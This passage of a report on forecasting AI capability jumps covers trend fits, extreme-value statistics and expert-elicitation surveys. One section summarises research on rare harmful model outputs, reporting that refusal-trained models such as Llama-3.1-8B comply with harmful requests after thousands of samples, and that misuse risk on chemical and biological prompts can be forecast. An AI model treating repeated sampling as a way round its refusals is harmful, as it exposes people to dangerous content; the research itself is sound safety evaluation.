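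A jump followed by a steeper trend has precedents. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new family of ceramics appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Physicists had thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but one of the new ceramics worked above 90. Grace thinks the change in growth rate is often the more basic event, and the discontinuity only its beginning. A forecaster who treats the arrival of reasoning models as a single jump and then returns to the old trend will therefore expect too little progress in the following years.

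In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises ever faster up to an inflection point and then flattens. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, already in the past. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in the horizon itself, the same errors they had fitted the sigmoid to minimise, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon.

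A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection, so this one, with its inflection in June 2025, implied a ceiling of twice the horizon at that date. That horizon was shorter than the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, so the ceiling was under ten hours. Claude Opus 4.6 later passed it. METR's estimates at that length are uncertain and it had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the simple sigmoid now looks wrong.

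Ge and colleagues also offer a version that these numbers do not refute. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two sigmoids, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. Basic ability passed its inflection in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. They prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids first grows exponentially, keeps rising as each component takes over from the one before, and flattens once the final component has levelled off. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. After that, the two are hard to tell apart because METR's estimates are reliable only up to 16 hours. The disagreement is about whether another advance as large as reasoning will arrive, and the three researchers say that fitting curves can't settle that.

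### Fitting a curve to the largest gains

A forecaster who wants the probability of an unprecedented gain can set the trend aside and study only the largest gains. Extreme-value statistics supply the reason this can work. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold follow nearly the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. If a gain has already passed the threshold u, the chance that it also passes some higher value y is

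(1 + ξ(y − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets how quickly the chance falls just above the threshold. The shape parameter ξ sets what happens far out:

- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(y − u)/β), an exponential tail.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and eventually behaves like a power law. Its average is infinite once ξ reaches 1.
- If ξ is negative, the chance reaches zero at y = u − β/ξ, which is the maximum. With u = 1.5, β = 2 and ξ = −0.5, for example, the maximum is 5.5.

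This result applies only to gains above the threshold u, so the forecaster multiplies it by the share of gains above u to get the chance for any given gain. If u is too low, ordinary gains distort the estimate of the tail, and if it is too high, too few gains are left to fit.

### An illustration with 25 ECI gains

For example, new leading models raised the ECI record 25 times between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Ten of those gains were larger than 1.5 points, and the largest was 6.1. If the forecaster sets the threshold at 1.5 points, the amounts by which the ten gains exceed it have a mean, m, of about 1.45 points and a standard deviation, s, of about 1.64.

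A simple method chooses the curve with the same average and standard deviation as the data. It gives ξ = ½(1 − m²/s²), or about 0.11, and β = m(1 − ξ), or about 1.29. Because the shape ξ is positive, the curve has no maximum. The probability that a gain past the threshold exceeds 10 points is (1 + 0.11 × 8.5/1.29)^(−1/0.11), or about 0.7%. Since 10 of the 25 gains passed the threshold, she multiplies by 0.4 and gets about 0.3% for the probability that the next record gains more than 10 points.

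Ten gains are far too few to estimate the shape precisely. A standard approximation for the error is (1 + ξ)/√10, or about 0.35, so the true shape could easily be 0 or 0.5. The next table keeps the average excess at 1.45 and changes only the shape.

| Shape assumed | Maximum | Chance that the next gain exceeds 10 points | Chance that it exceeds 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | About 10 points | Practically zero | Zero |
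| 0 | None | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.11 | None | 0.3% | 0.007% |
| 0.5 | None | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Excluding the negative shape, the estimates differ by less than a factor of ten for 10 points and by a factor of about 2,000 for 20 points. At seven records a year, the middle column implies a 1% to 6% chance per year of at least one gain above 10 points. The last row shows the highest shape this method can return, because m²/s² can't be negative. The method could therefore never detect a tail with an infinite average.

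The shape parameter matters even more when the forecaster converts ECI points to time horizons. Under the rule of thumb that five ECI points double the horizon, any positive shape parameter for jumps measured in ECI points makes the average increase in horizon infinite.

The positive shape estimate depends on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1. They were released in September and December 2024, and each raised the record by roughly six points. Without them, the eight remaining gains above 1.5 points are closely bunched, and the same method gives a shape of about −0.63, which implies a maximum gain of about 3.3 points. An analyst who had only those eight gains would have estimated a maximum little more than half the size of the gains from o1-preview and o1.

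The result also depends on the companies' release schedules. If OpenAI had skipped o1-preview, o1 alone would have raised the record by about 12 points. The fitted shape would be about 0.35, and the estimated chance that the next gain exceeds 10 points would rise from 0.3% to about 1%, even though the technology would have been the same. Epoch AI deals with a similar problem by interpolating between releases, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress.

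The calculation also treats the 25 gains as independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which they are not. The two largest came within three months of each other, and both were caused by the introduction of reasoning models. METR later found that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, which is another reason to doubt that older gains are a good guide to the next one.

The forecaster can avoid the curve by using the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, an event with a probability of 11.3% has about a 5% chance of not happening in 25 trials, since 0.887²⁵ is about 0.05, and 3/25, or 12%, is close to 11.3%. None of the 25 ECI gains exceeded 6.1 points, so the chance that the next one does could be as high as 12%.

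The same 12% applies to gains above 10 points, or above 50, because none of those has occurred either. The reduction from 12% to 0.1–0.9% therefore comes entirely from assuming that the curve continues smoothly beyond the data. For the rule of three to give 1%, the forecaster would need 300 records without such a gain, which would take more than forty years at the present rate.

### Why the record rarely fixes a maximum

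Observing more gains would narrow the range of shapes but would do much less to pin down the maximum. Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl (2011) studied this problem for earthquakes in *Estimation of the maximum magnitude*. They used the usual model, in which magnitudes follow an exponential distribution cut off at a maximum M, and showed that at any confidence level, the interval for M has a real chance of extending to infinity.

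The ECI gains show why. Suppose, again as an illustration, that excesses above 1.5 points follow an exponential curve with an average of 1.45, cut off at a maximum gain of M. The ten observed excesses are then (1 − e^(−(M − 1.5)/1.45))^(−10) times as likely as they would be with no maximum. This ratio is about 1.5 if M is 6.1, the lowest value the record allows, and 1.03 if M is 10. The gains so far are almost as likely with no maximum as with a maximum of 10, so they give hardly any reason to prefer one to the other.

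Bayesian methods do not remove the difficulty. They multiply the prior probability of each value of M by its likelihood. Because the likelihood levels off above zero as M increases, a prior that treats all values of M alike gives an infinite total, which cannot be converted into probabilities. Imposing an upper limit on M makes the total finite, but the limit then determines the estimate. For the ECI gains, spreading the prior evenly between 6.1 and 50 points gives an average estimate of about 28, and extending it to 500 gives about 253. Holschneider and colleagues call intervals calculated this way "essentially meaningless" and add that even a well-informed prior changes only when an extreme event occurs.

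*Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?* (Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues, 2014) asks whether an earthquake catalogue can distinguish between two proposed maximums, which is easier than estimating the maximum. Japan has records of 180 earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 9 since the year 684. With these records, the best possible test of a maximum of 9.0 against no maximum, if allowed to reject 9.0 wrongly 5% of the time, would still miss the absence of a maximum in about 7% of cases. To cut that to one in 10,000, which the researchers consider appropriate for critical facilities, the test would have to reject a true maximum of 9.0 more than 99% of the time.

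They calculate that an adequate test needs about 90 earthquakes within one magnitude unit below the proposed maximum. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each magnitude unit. Under the exponential curve, ECI gains become ten times rarer with about every 3.3 points. Testing a maximum of 10 points would therefore take about 90 gains between 6.7 and 10 points, and none has occurred so far. At the present rate, collecting them would take more than a thousand years.

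Zöller and Holschneider (2016), in *The earthquake history in a fault zone tells us almost nothing*, conclude that seismologists should dismiss estimates of maximum magnitude based only on a fault zone's own record, because only its few largest earthquakes contribute any information. Evidence from a different period, such as geological traces of ancient earthquakes, might narrow the estimate, but satellite measurements of ground movement over the same decades add little to the catalogue. Similarly, a second benchmark index covering the same AI models would add little to ECI. The history of other technologies is a separate source of evidence, but it is much less closely connected to AI than an ancient earthquake is to the fault that caused it.

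### Where the method works better: rare model outputs

The same statistics work much better for estimating how often an existing AI model will produce something rare and harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows why such rare outputs matter. If users send a model a million requests a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the model will produce one harmful answer a day on average.

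Small tests miss these cases. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, it complied with 1.6%. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had complied at least once with 74%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst case in a large deployment from a small test. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each one is. They then extend the line to rarer prompts. This assumes that the tail of the scores has a shape parameter of zero.

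Suppose the worst prompt in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Each further tenfold increase in prompts should cut it by another third, to 6.1 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 4.1 for the worst in 100,000. Those values correspond to success about once in 460 attempts and once in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts could therefore provide evidence of a serious problem at 100,000 prompts, even if the test produced no harmful answers.

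The researchers tested such forecasts on 100,000 generated prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In one set of forecasts, they used 900 prompts to predict the risk across 90,000, and 86% of the misuse predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all test sizes, their forecasts of the single worst prompt were that close 72% of the time. They underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

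Both this method and the ECI illustration fit a tail to only ten values. But Jones and colleagues could check how often their forecast was wrong by drawing thousands of fresh prompts from the same source and running them on the same model. No such check is possible with ECI, because each new record comes from a different model and nobody can rerun the period from 2023 to 2026.

Estimating rare probabilities can also take fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered version, and then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But they found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a forecast holds only for prompts similar to those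 in the test.

Bulk sampling can also help with capability jumps, by revealing weak abilities before they affect scores. If three successive models solve a hard task once in 10,000 attempts, once in 1,000 and once in 100, an evaluator who gives each model one attempt will most likely record three failures, while one who takes many thousands of samples from each will see the success rate rise tenfold at every step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends taking more samples for this reason, but notes that extrapolating in this way requires tasks that today's models can solve at least occasionally, which rules out abilities that start from zero.

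### Do thresholds create heavy tails?

Heavy tails could also come from the way AI systems work, in which case the forecaster might not have to infer them from a handful of gains. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, considers an AI system whose control parameter α, perhaps the computing power used to train it, varies at random. Below a critical value αc, the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above αc, it jumps to a distant state, and the loss depends on how far it jumps.

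For very large losses, the paper's theorem equates the chance of a loss greater than y with the chance that α exceeds the threshold αc by more than η(y), which shrinks to zero as y grows. If that were right, an estimate of the chance of crossing the threshold would also be an estimate of the chance of an extreme loss.

The theorem can't hold as stated if losses are finite. As y grows and η(y) shrinks, the second probability rises towards the chance of crossing at all. If that chance is 5%, there would be a 5% chance of a loss greater than any number. For finite losses, the probability of a loss greater than y has to fall towards zero as y grows.

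The proof assumes that the jump becomes infinitely large as α approaches the threshold αc from above, so a loss greater than y requires α to land in a narrow band just above αc. For illustration, let α be equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 below the threshold to 1 above it, and let the loss be 1/√(α − αc) when α is above the threshold. The chance of crossing is 50%. A loss above 10 requires α to land less than 0.01 above the threshold, which has a chance of 0.5%, and a loss above 100 has a chance of 0.005%. This tail is heavy only because the jump is infinite at the threshold.

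Perrier's worked example behaves in the opposite way. It uses a fold, a standard model of sudden change, and takes the size of the jump to be proportional to √(α − αc), which is zero at the threshold αc and grows beyond it. With the same range for α, the loss can never exceed 1. Large losses would need values of α far past the threshold, so the tail of the losses depends on the tail of α. If the excess of α over the threshold has an exponential tail, the losses have a thinner one. Perrier gets a heavy tail by assuming that α can grow very large and has a suitable tail.

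One part of the argument holds. Because no loss occurs below the threshold, the chance of a loss of any size is at most the chance of crossing it. If the chance of crossing is 5%, the chance of a catastrophic loss is at most 5%. Applying this to AI would require identifying the control parameter and its critical value, and Perrier treats the choice of parameter as an open question.

Past technological thresholds have produced large jumps of a finite and sometimes predictable size. As Grace describes, aeroplanes had no effect on the speed of crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was around four times as fast as the quickest liner, so years of steady improvement in aircraft speed appeared in the transatlantic record all at once. Intercontinental missiles had to travel at about 7,000 knots to cover the distance, so anyone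 following the progress of rockets could have predicted the approximate size of the jump in speed.

AI agents can show the same pattern. In the earlier example of a 100-step cyberattack, a tenfold cut in the error rate per step raised the success rate from almost zero to more than a third. An evaluator who counted only completed attacks would see almost none and then a sudden jump, but one who measured errors per step could calculate the size of that jump in advance.

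## Asking experts for tail probabilities

Fitting curves to 25 ECI records left the chance of a gain above 20 points uncertain by a factor of about 2,000. People who work on AI know things those records do not contain, such as which training methods developers are trying and how many chips they have ordered. Expert elicitation turns such knowledge into probabilities. Analysts have used it for decades on rare events such as reactor accidents and volcanic eruptions, and have learned that the answers depend heavily on the order and form of the questions.

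### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the forecaster wants a panel's view of next year's gain in ECI. She needs a question whose answer someone can later check, so she asks by how many points the highest ECI score a year from today will exceed today's highest, with both calculated under the same version of the index. She also states what counts if a developer keeps its best model private. If she asked "How big could the next jump be?", panellists would read the question differently and no result could prove them wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that different framings of the same AI milestone can move experts' estimated dates by 10 to 15 years.

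She then chooses panellists, including people who build or study frontier models and people who have forecast accurately in other fields, and gives them all the same background data.

The facilitator asks for the extremes before the median, because people who start from a central value tend to move too little away from it and give intervals that are too narrow. Each panellist names a capability gain that they think the real gain has only a 1% chance of exceeding. They then imagine that the real gain has exceeded it, explain how that could have happened, and revise the number if the explanation sounds plausible. They do the same at the low end.

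The panellists also state the chance of passing fixed thresholds, say 30, 45 and 90 points, as a check on their quantiles. A 99% quantile of 30 points implies a 1% chance of a larger gain, so a panellist who gives that a 5% chance has to decide which answer to keep. The highest threshold should be far above what anybody expects. If it is only 30 points, a panellist who fears a gain of 35 and one who fears a gain of 200 can give identical answers, and the threshold in effect serves as a cap that nobody has justified.

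Small probabilities need a finer scale than whole percentages. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human-level intelligence. Respondents chose from a menu in steps of 1%. The median answer was 10%, but anyone who believed the chance was 1 in 500 had to choose either zero or 1%, which is five times their estimate.

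The form of the answer can matter more than the rounding. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Respondents who answered in the form "1 in X" and saw example probabilities, such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. An analyst who sees such a large gap has learned very little about the probability of extinction, but she can at least ask each panellist in both formats and have them reconcile their answers.

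Panellists then write down their reasons, which often reveal that they misread the question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which some people forecast a score above 1.82 on a machine-learning benchmark whose maximum score was 1.82. Their written reasons suggest they had not considered that the benchmark had a maximum.

Finally, the panellists read one another's reasons and answer again in private, and the analyst combines the results. Two established protocols handle this last stage very differently.

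### SHELF: agreeing on one curve

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, which combines experts' answers through discussion. Each expert studies a dossier of evidence and privately gives a plausible lowest and highest value, a median, and two quartiles. The quartiles are the values the expert thinks have a 25% and a 75% chance of being too high. Software fits a curve to each expert's answers. A facilitator shows everyone the curves, and the experts discuss why they differ. They then agree on the distribution that an impartial observer would hold after listening to them.

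Discussion helps the tail when one expert knows of a route to a large jump that the others have overlooked. It can hurt when a confident speaker talks the group out of an unusual view. But the far tail also depends on which curve the software fits. For illustration, suppose the group agrees on quartiles of 10 and 20 ECI points and a median of 15:

| Curve fitted to the same three answers | Chance of a gain above 30 points | Chance of a gain above 45 points |
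|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 2.2% | 0.003% |
| Student's t (3 degrees of freedom), which has power-law tails | 5.3% | 1.0% |

Both curves fit everything the experts said, but their probabilities of a gain above 45 points differ by a factor of more than 300. A good facilitator therefore reads the implied 99% quantile back to the group and asks whether they believe it.

### Cooke's method: weighting experts by a test

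The mathematician Roger Cooke's method tests experts instead of having them discuss their estimates. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the quantity of interest and for a set of test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find that 5% of the true answers fall below the 5% quantile, 45% between the 5% and 50% quantiles, 45% between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and 5% above the 95% quantile. The analyst calculates the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern at least as much as the real expert did. The expert's weight is that probability multiplied by a score that is higher for narrower intervals.

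Suppose two experts answer 20 test questions about past AI progress. The true answers fall into Anna's four ranges, from lowest to highest, 1, 8, 9 and 2 times, and into Ben's 1, 6, 7 and 6 times. Their calibration scores are about 0.83 and 0.004, so Anna gets roughly 190 times Ben's weight before the analyst considers how narrow their ranges are. The true answer exceeded Ben's 95% quantile six times, when one time was expected, so the method practically removes him from the panel.

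This method is useful for AI because it penalises experts whose upper limits have been too low. However, with 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see only about one answer above their 95% quantile, so the questions can't show whether anyone's 99.9% quantile is accurate. The standard version of the method also cuts off the tail. It takes the range from the lowest 5% quantile to the highest 95% quantile that any expert gave, extends it at each end by a tenth of its width, and assigns zero probability to anything outside. If the panel's quantiles for next year's ECI gain run from 5 to 35 points, the method assigns zero probability to a gain above 38.

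### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

An analyst without test questions usually weights every panellist equally, but she still has to choose a formula for combining their estimates. Suppose Anna gives a 1% chance of a gain above 30 points, and Ben gives 20%. The simple average is 10.5%. To take the geometric mean of odds instead, she converts Anna's estimate to odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101, and Ben's to 1 to 4, or 0.25. The square root of their product is 0.050, which converts back to a probability of 0.050/1.050, or about 4.8%. If a safeguard would pay for itself whenever the chance exceeds 7%, she would buy it only if she used the simple average.

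The gap widens further out. Suppose that for every 10 points above 30, Anna's probability falls tenfold and Ben's halves:

| Gain | Anna | Ben | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 points | 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Above 60 points | 0.001% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.05% |

If a panel's answers are averaged, the panellist who expects the heaviest tail ends up determining the panel's tail, because the average can never fall below that person's answer divided by the number of panellists. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness. A single answer of zero makes the whole result zero, even if the panellist only rounded down from 0.3%. The median is less prone to both problems in a larger panel, but it can fail to reflect the views of a well-informed minority. If nine people say 1% and one says 20%, the median is 1%, the geometric mean of odds is 1.4% and the average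 is 2.9%.

Statisticians who favour the geometric mean note that it gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after an analyst combines their answers. Suppose both experts learn a fact that multiplies their odds by four. The geometric mean gives 16.7% in either order. The average gives 26.9% if the experts update first and 31.9% if the analyst updates the combined figure.

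The average makes more sense when the experts hold different theories and nobody knows which is right. If Ben's theory has an even chance of being right, his 20% should get half the weight. AI jumps are closer to this case, because people disagree about whether automated research will speed up its own progress. An average is therefore the better default for the tail, provided the analyst also publishes the individual answers so that readers can see when one person's answer accounts for most of the estimate.

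### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Institute ran the tournament that produced the extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. Its 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters had ranked in the top 2% of an earlier forecasting contest sponsored by US intelligence agencies. According to Hadshar, who wrote an account of the AI questions with the Institute, participants worked through four stages. They refined their forecasts and reasons with teammates, and the organisers gave prizes for good reasons.

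Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they scored questions about years after 2030 by how well participants predicted the answers of other experts and superforecasters. Those who did this best gave lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure, only five people, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. This may not mean that better forecasters worry less, because the superforecasters' advantage in the scoring came from predicting other superforecasters, and rewarding people for guessing the group's view gives them no reason to defend an unusual tail estimate.

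By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Participants had forecast the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and this question is the closest available test of a tail probability for AI capability. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

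An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so one surprise proves little. But participants also underestimated language models on three benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. On average across all four questions, superforecasters gave what happened a 9.7% probability and experts gave it 24.6%. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four results would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the questions were not independent, since faster progress in language models contributed to all four results. A fairer reading is that participants made one large mistake about the pace of AI, which affected all four forecasts.

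Superforecasters and experts didn't underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

The forecasters' intervals were also too narrow. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* lists the tournament's 90% intervals for yearly progress in AI algorithms. The lowest end, from superforecasters, corresponds to efficiency growing 1.2-fold a year, and the highest, from experts, to 1.7-fold. Bengio and colleagues report a range of twofold to sixfold. Definitions of algorithmic progress vary, but the two ranges don't overlap. For yearly growth in spending, the experts' interval ended at 19.5% and the superforecasters'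 at 11%, while Epoch's started at 34%.

### The pilot on research acceleration

The tournament's questions on AI capability were mostly about when a milestone would be reached. The pilot that Bengio and colleagues cite was directly about a jump. METR and the Institute ran it with only eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, as METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes. They asked whether progress in effective compute during some two-year period before 2029 would match that of the six years from the start of 2018, a threefold speed-up. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

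The researchers defined effective compute by how much more computing power a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. No single benchmark can compare models that far apart, so a hypothetical panel of experts would judge when two models were equally capable by their economic value. Some participants still seem to have understood the question differently. Experts generally took a threefold speed-up to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, but superforecasters were split on whether it did.

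Participants thought the speed-up was most likely to come from techniques applied after initial training, and unlikely to come from faster growth in physical computing power. They also gave new estimates under several hypothetical conditions. Supposing that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects raised the superforecasters' median to 18%, but raised the experts' median only from 20% to 20.5%. If a single forecaster's estimate changed that little, she would have to think the condition either almost certain to be met or almost irrelevant. This does not have to be true of a group's median, because a different person can be in the middle on each question.

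Some of these medians could change a lot if one person answered differently, because the median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, and METR notes that participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The pilot also covers only one point on the tail. If a panellist puts the chance of a threefold speed-up at 8%, their probability for a tenfold one might be 4% or 0.01%, so a fuller survey should cover both.

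The question has no answer yet. METR later found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is a step towards a threefold speed-up. But METR compared growth in capability with the pace in 2024 and 2025, whereas the pilot compares growth in effective compute with the pace from 2018 to 2024.

### LEAP and its rapid-progress scenario

The Institute's largest effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports on the first three surveys, which drew 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Narayanan, who rejects probability estimates for extinction, co-wrote the paper. LEAP mostly covers checkable milestones, which he accepts as subjects for forecasting.

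Panellists answer five or six questions a month, with reasons, and can win prizes for accuracy. Only 8% of those who joined worked at a leading AI company, against 18% of invitees, and 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, against 14% of invitees. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences left the results almost unchanged, but it could not correct for unmeasured differences, such as how much someone knew about unreleased models.

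For most numerical questions, LEAP collects only the median and quartiles, so a quarter of each person's probability lies somewhere above the highest number they gave. To get a full distribution, Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves, but they warn that the tails depend on the choice of curve. About half of the total spread comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, and quoting only the median leaves out both.

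The panel's best-known result about fast progress comes from a question with three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compress years of research into days or weeks, outcompete any human software engineer and independently find new cures for cancer. The Institute initially reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slowest one a 28% chance.

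Panellists had forecast what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030, which is different from the probability of that scenario. One panellist might think there is a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone picks "rapid". Another might be certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of colleagues will call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 23%. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the Institute reworded its claim after readers objected. The new wording was that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say the rapid scenario fits best.

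Even if the 23% were a probability, it would tell us little about the far tail, because "rapid" is the top category and covers everything from a close match with the description to progress many times faster. A fourth scenario, well beyond the third, would have shown how the panel divides that 23%.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated an earlier question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. Superforecasters had raised their average answer by 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale, and experts by 0.20 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Asking a panel the same question repeatedly lets a forecaster see opinion change before outcomes are known.

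### Did the panels miss the median or the tail?

LEAP is new, but several of its short-range forecasts can already be checked against results. So can those from a separate survey that the AI Digest website ran at the end of 2024. Its 421 respondents, most with some experience in AI, forecast the state of AI a year later.

| Panel | Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, late 2025 | Best score on hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench Pro) in 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
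| LEAP, spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI Digest | Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest | Software bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest | Hacking contest tasks (Cybench), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
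| AI Digest | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The programming result looks the worst for the experts. GPT-5.2 solved five problems, or 33% of the set, while the previous best models had each solved one. The median expert had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, and on a test that small, a few lucky answers can look like years of progress.

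The longer-range forecasts have done worse. Murphy and colleagues' median expert expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, but in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the harder fourth tier. The comparison is rough because Epoch corrected many of the problems between the forecast and that result. Still, AI very probably reached the median forecast for 2030 about four years early.

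Forecasters seem to have anchored on past growth. Many of the AI Digest respondents explained their revenue forecasts by extending growth of two to three times a year. Even from an updated starting figure of $6.4 billion, that rate would have given at most $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold. But Epoch thinks some Cybench forecasters went wrong because they did not extend the trend at all, and because they expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

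Apart from the olympiad result, nearly all of these are cases where the outcome missed the median forecast. Outcomes should exceed a good median half the time, so a single miss doesn't show that a forecast was bad, and the AI Digest medians were close on most benchmarks. The evidence of bias is that the larger errors fall in the same direction.

A median that is too low also makes the tail too thin, though by a limited amount. If the forecaster's original table has the right shape but the true median gain is 20 ECI points instead of 15, the chance of a gain above 30 points rises from 2% to about 5.5%, and the chance of a gain above 45 points rises from 0.5% to about 0.8%. Choosing the wrong curve for the same quartiles changed the chance of a gain above 45 points by a factor of more than 300, and none of these panels has tested the choice of curve.

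Testing whether experts' tail probabilities are calibrated would be slow. LEAP poses five or six questions a month, or about 66 a year. If panellists gave a 99% quantile for each and were perfectly calibrated, fewer than one result a year would exceed it on average. A year of fast AI progress could also push many results above their quantiles at once, and because they shared a cause, they would count as little more than a single observation.

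### Experts, superforecasters or neither

The argument for asking AI experts is that they know the technology. The tournament supports this, since experts gave the actual outcome a higher probability than superforecasters did on all four AI questions. But they may already have lost this advantage. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

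Superforecasters have a proven record on questions about politics and economics, and they have no stake in whether AI succeeds. Hadshar adds that they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists. But she also notes little evidence that their skill carries over to technical fields, long horizons or events unlike past ones, and a capability jump involves at least two of these. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate over all 38 tournament questions.

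We also can't tell whose long-range forecasts to believe from their accuracy on short-range questions. In the tournament, participants' scores were almost uncorrelated with their views on risks by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

A sceptic could argue that neither group is worth consulting, because individual tournament participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits simple rules.

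For an ordinary year, the sceptic is probably right, and the forecaster can take her median from the trend. But a jump is by definition a departure from the trend, so the rule gives it no probability. She needs a panel for the tail, and she should ask both groups and report their answers separately. In another LEAP survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked many of its questions about catastrophic risks under specified scenarios of AI progress. Doing the same for jumps would separate how likely a panellist thinks automated research is from how much she thinks it would speed up AI progress.

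## Deriving the tail from models of AI-driven research

The expert panels disagreed about how much faster AI would advance if AI systems did the research. Past gains can't resolve this disagreement because human researchers produced nearly all of them. A forecaster can build a causal model by writing down the factors that produce progress, estimating each from the record, and changing the one that automation would change. Such a model can describe a year unlike any so far, but the accuracy of its tail depends on the equation and the numbers she puts into it.

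### An equation for research

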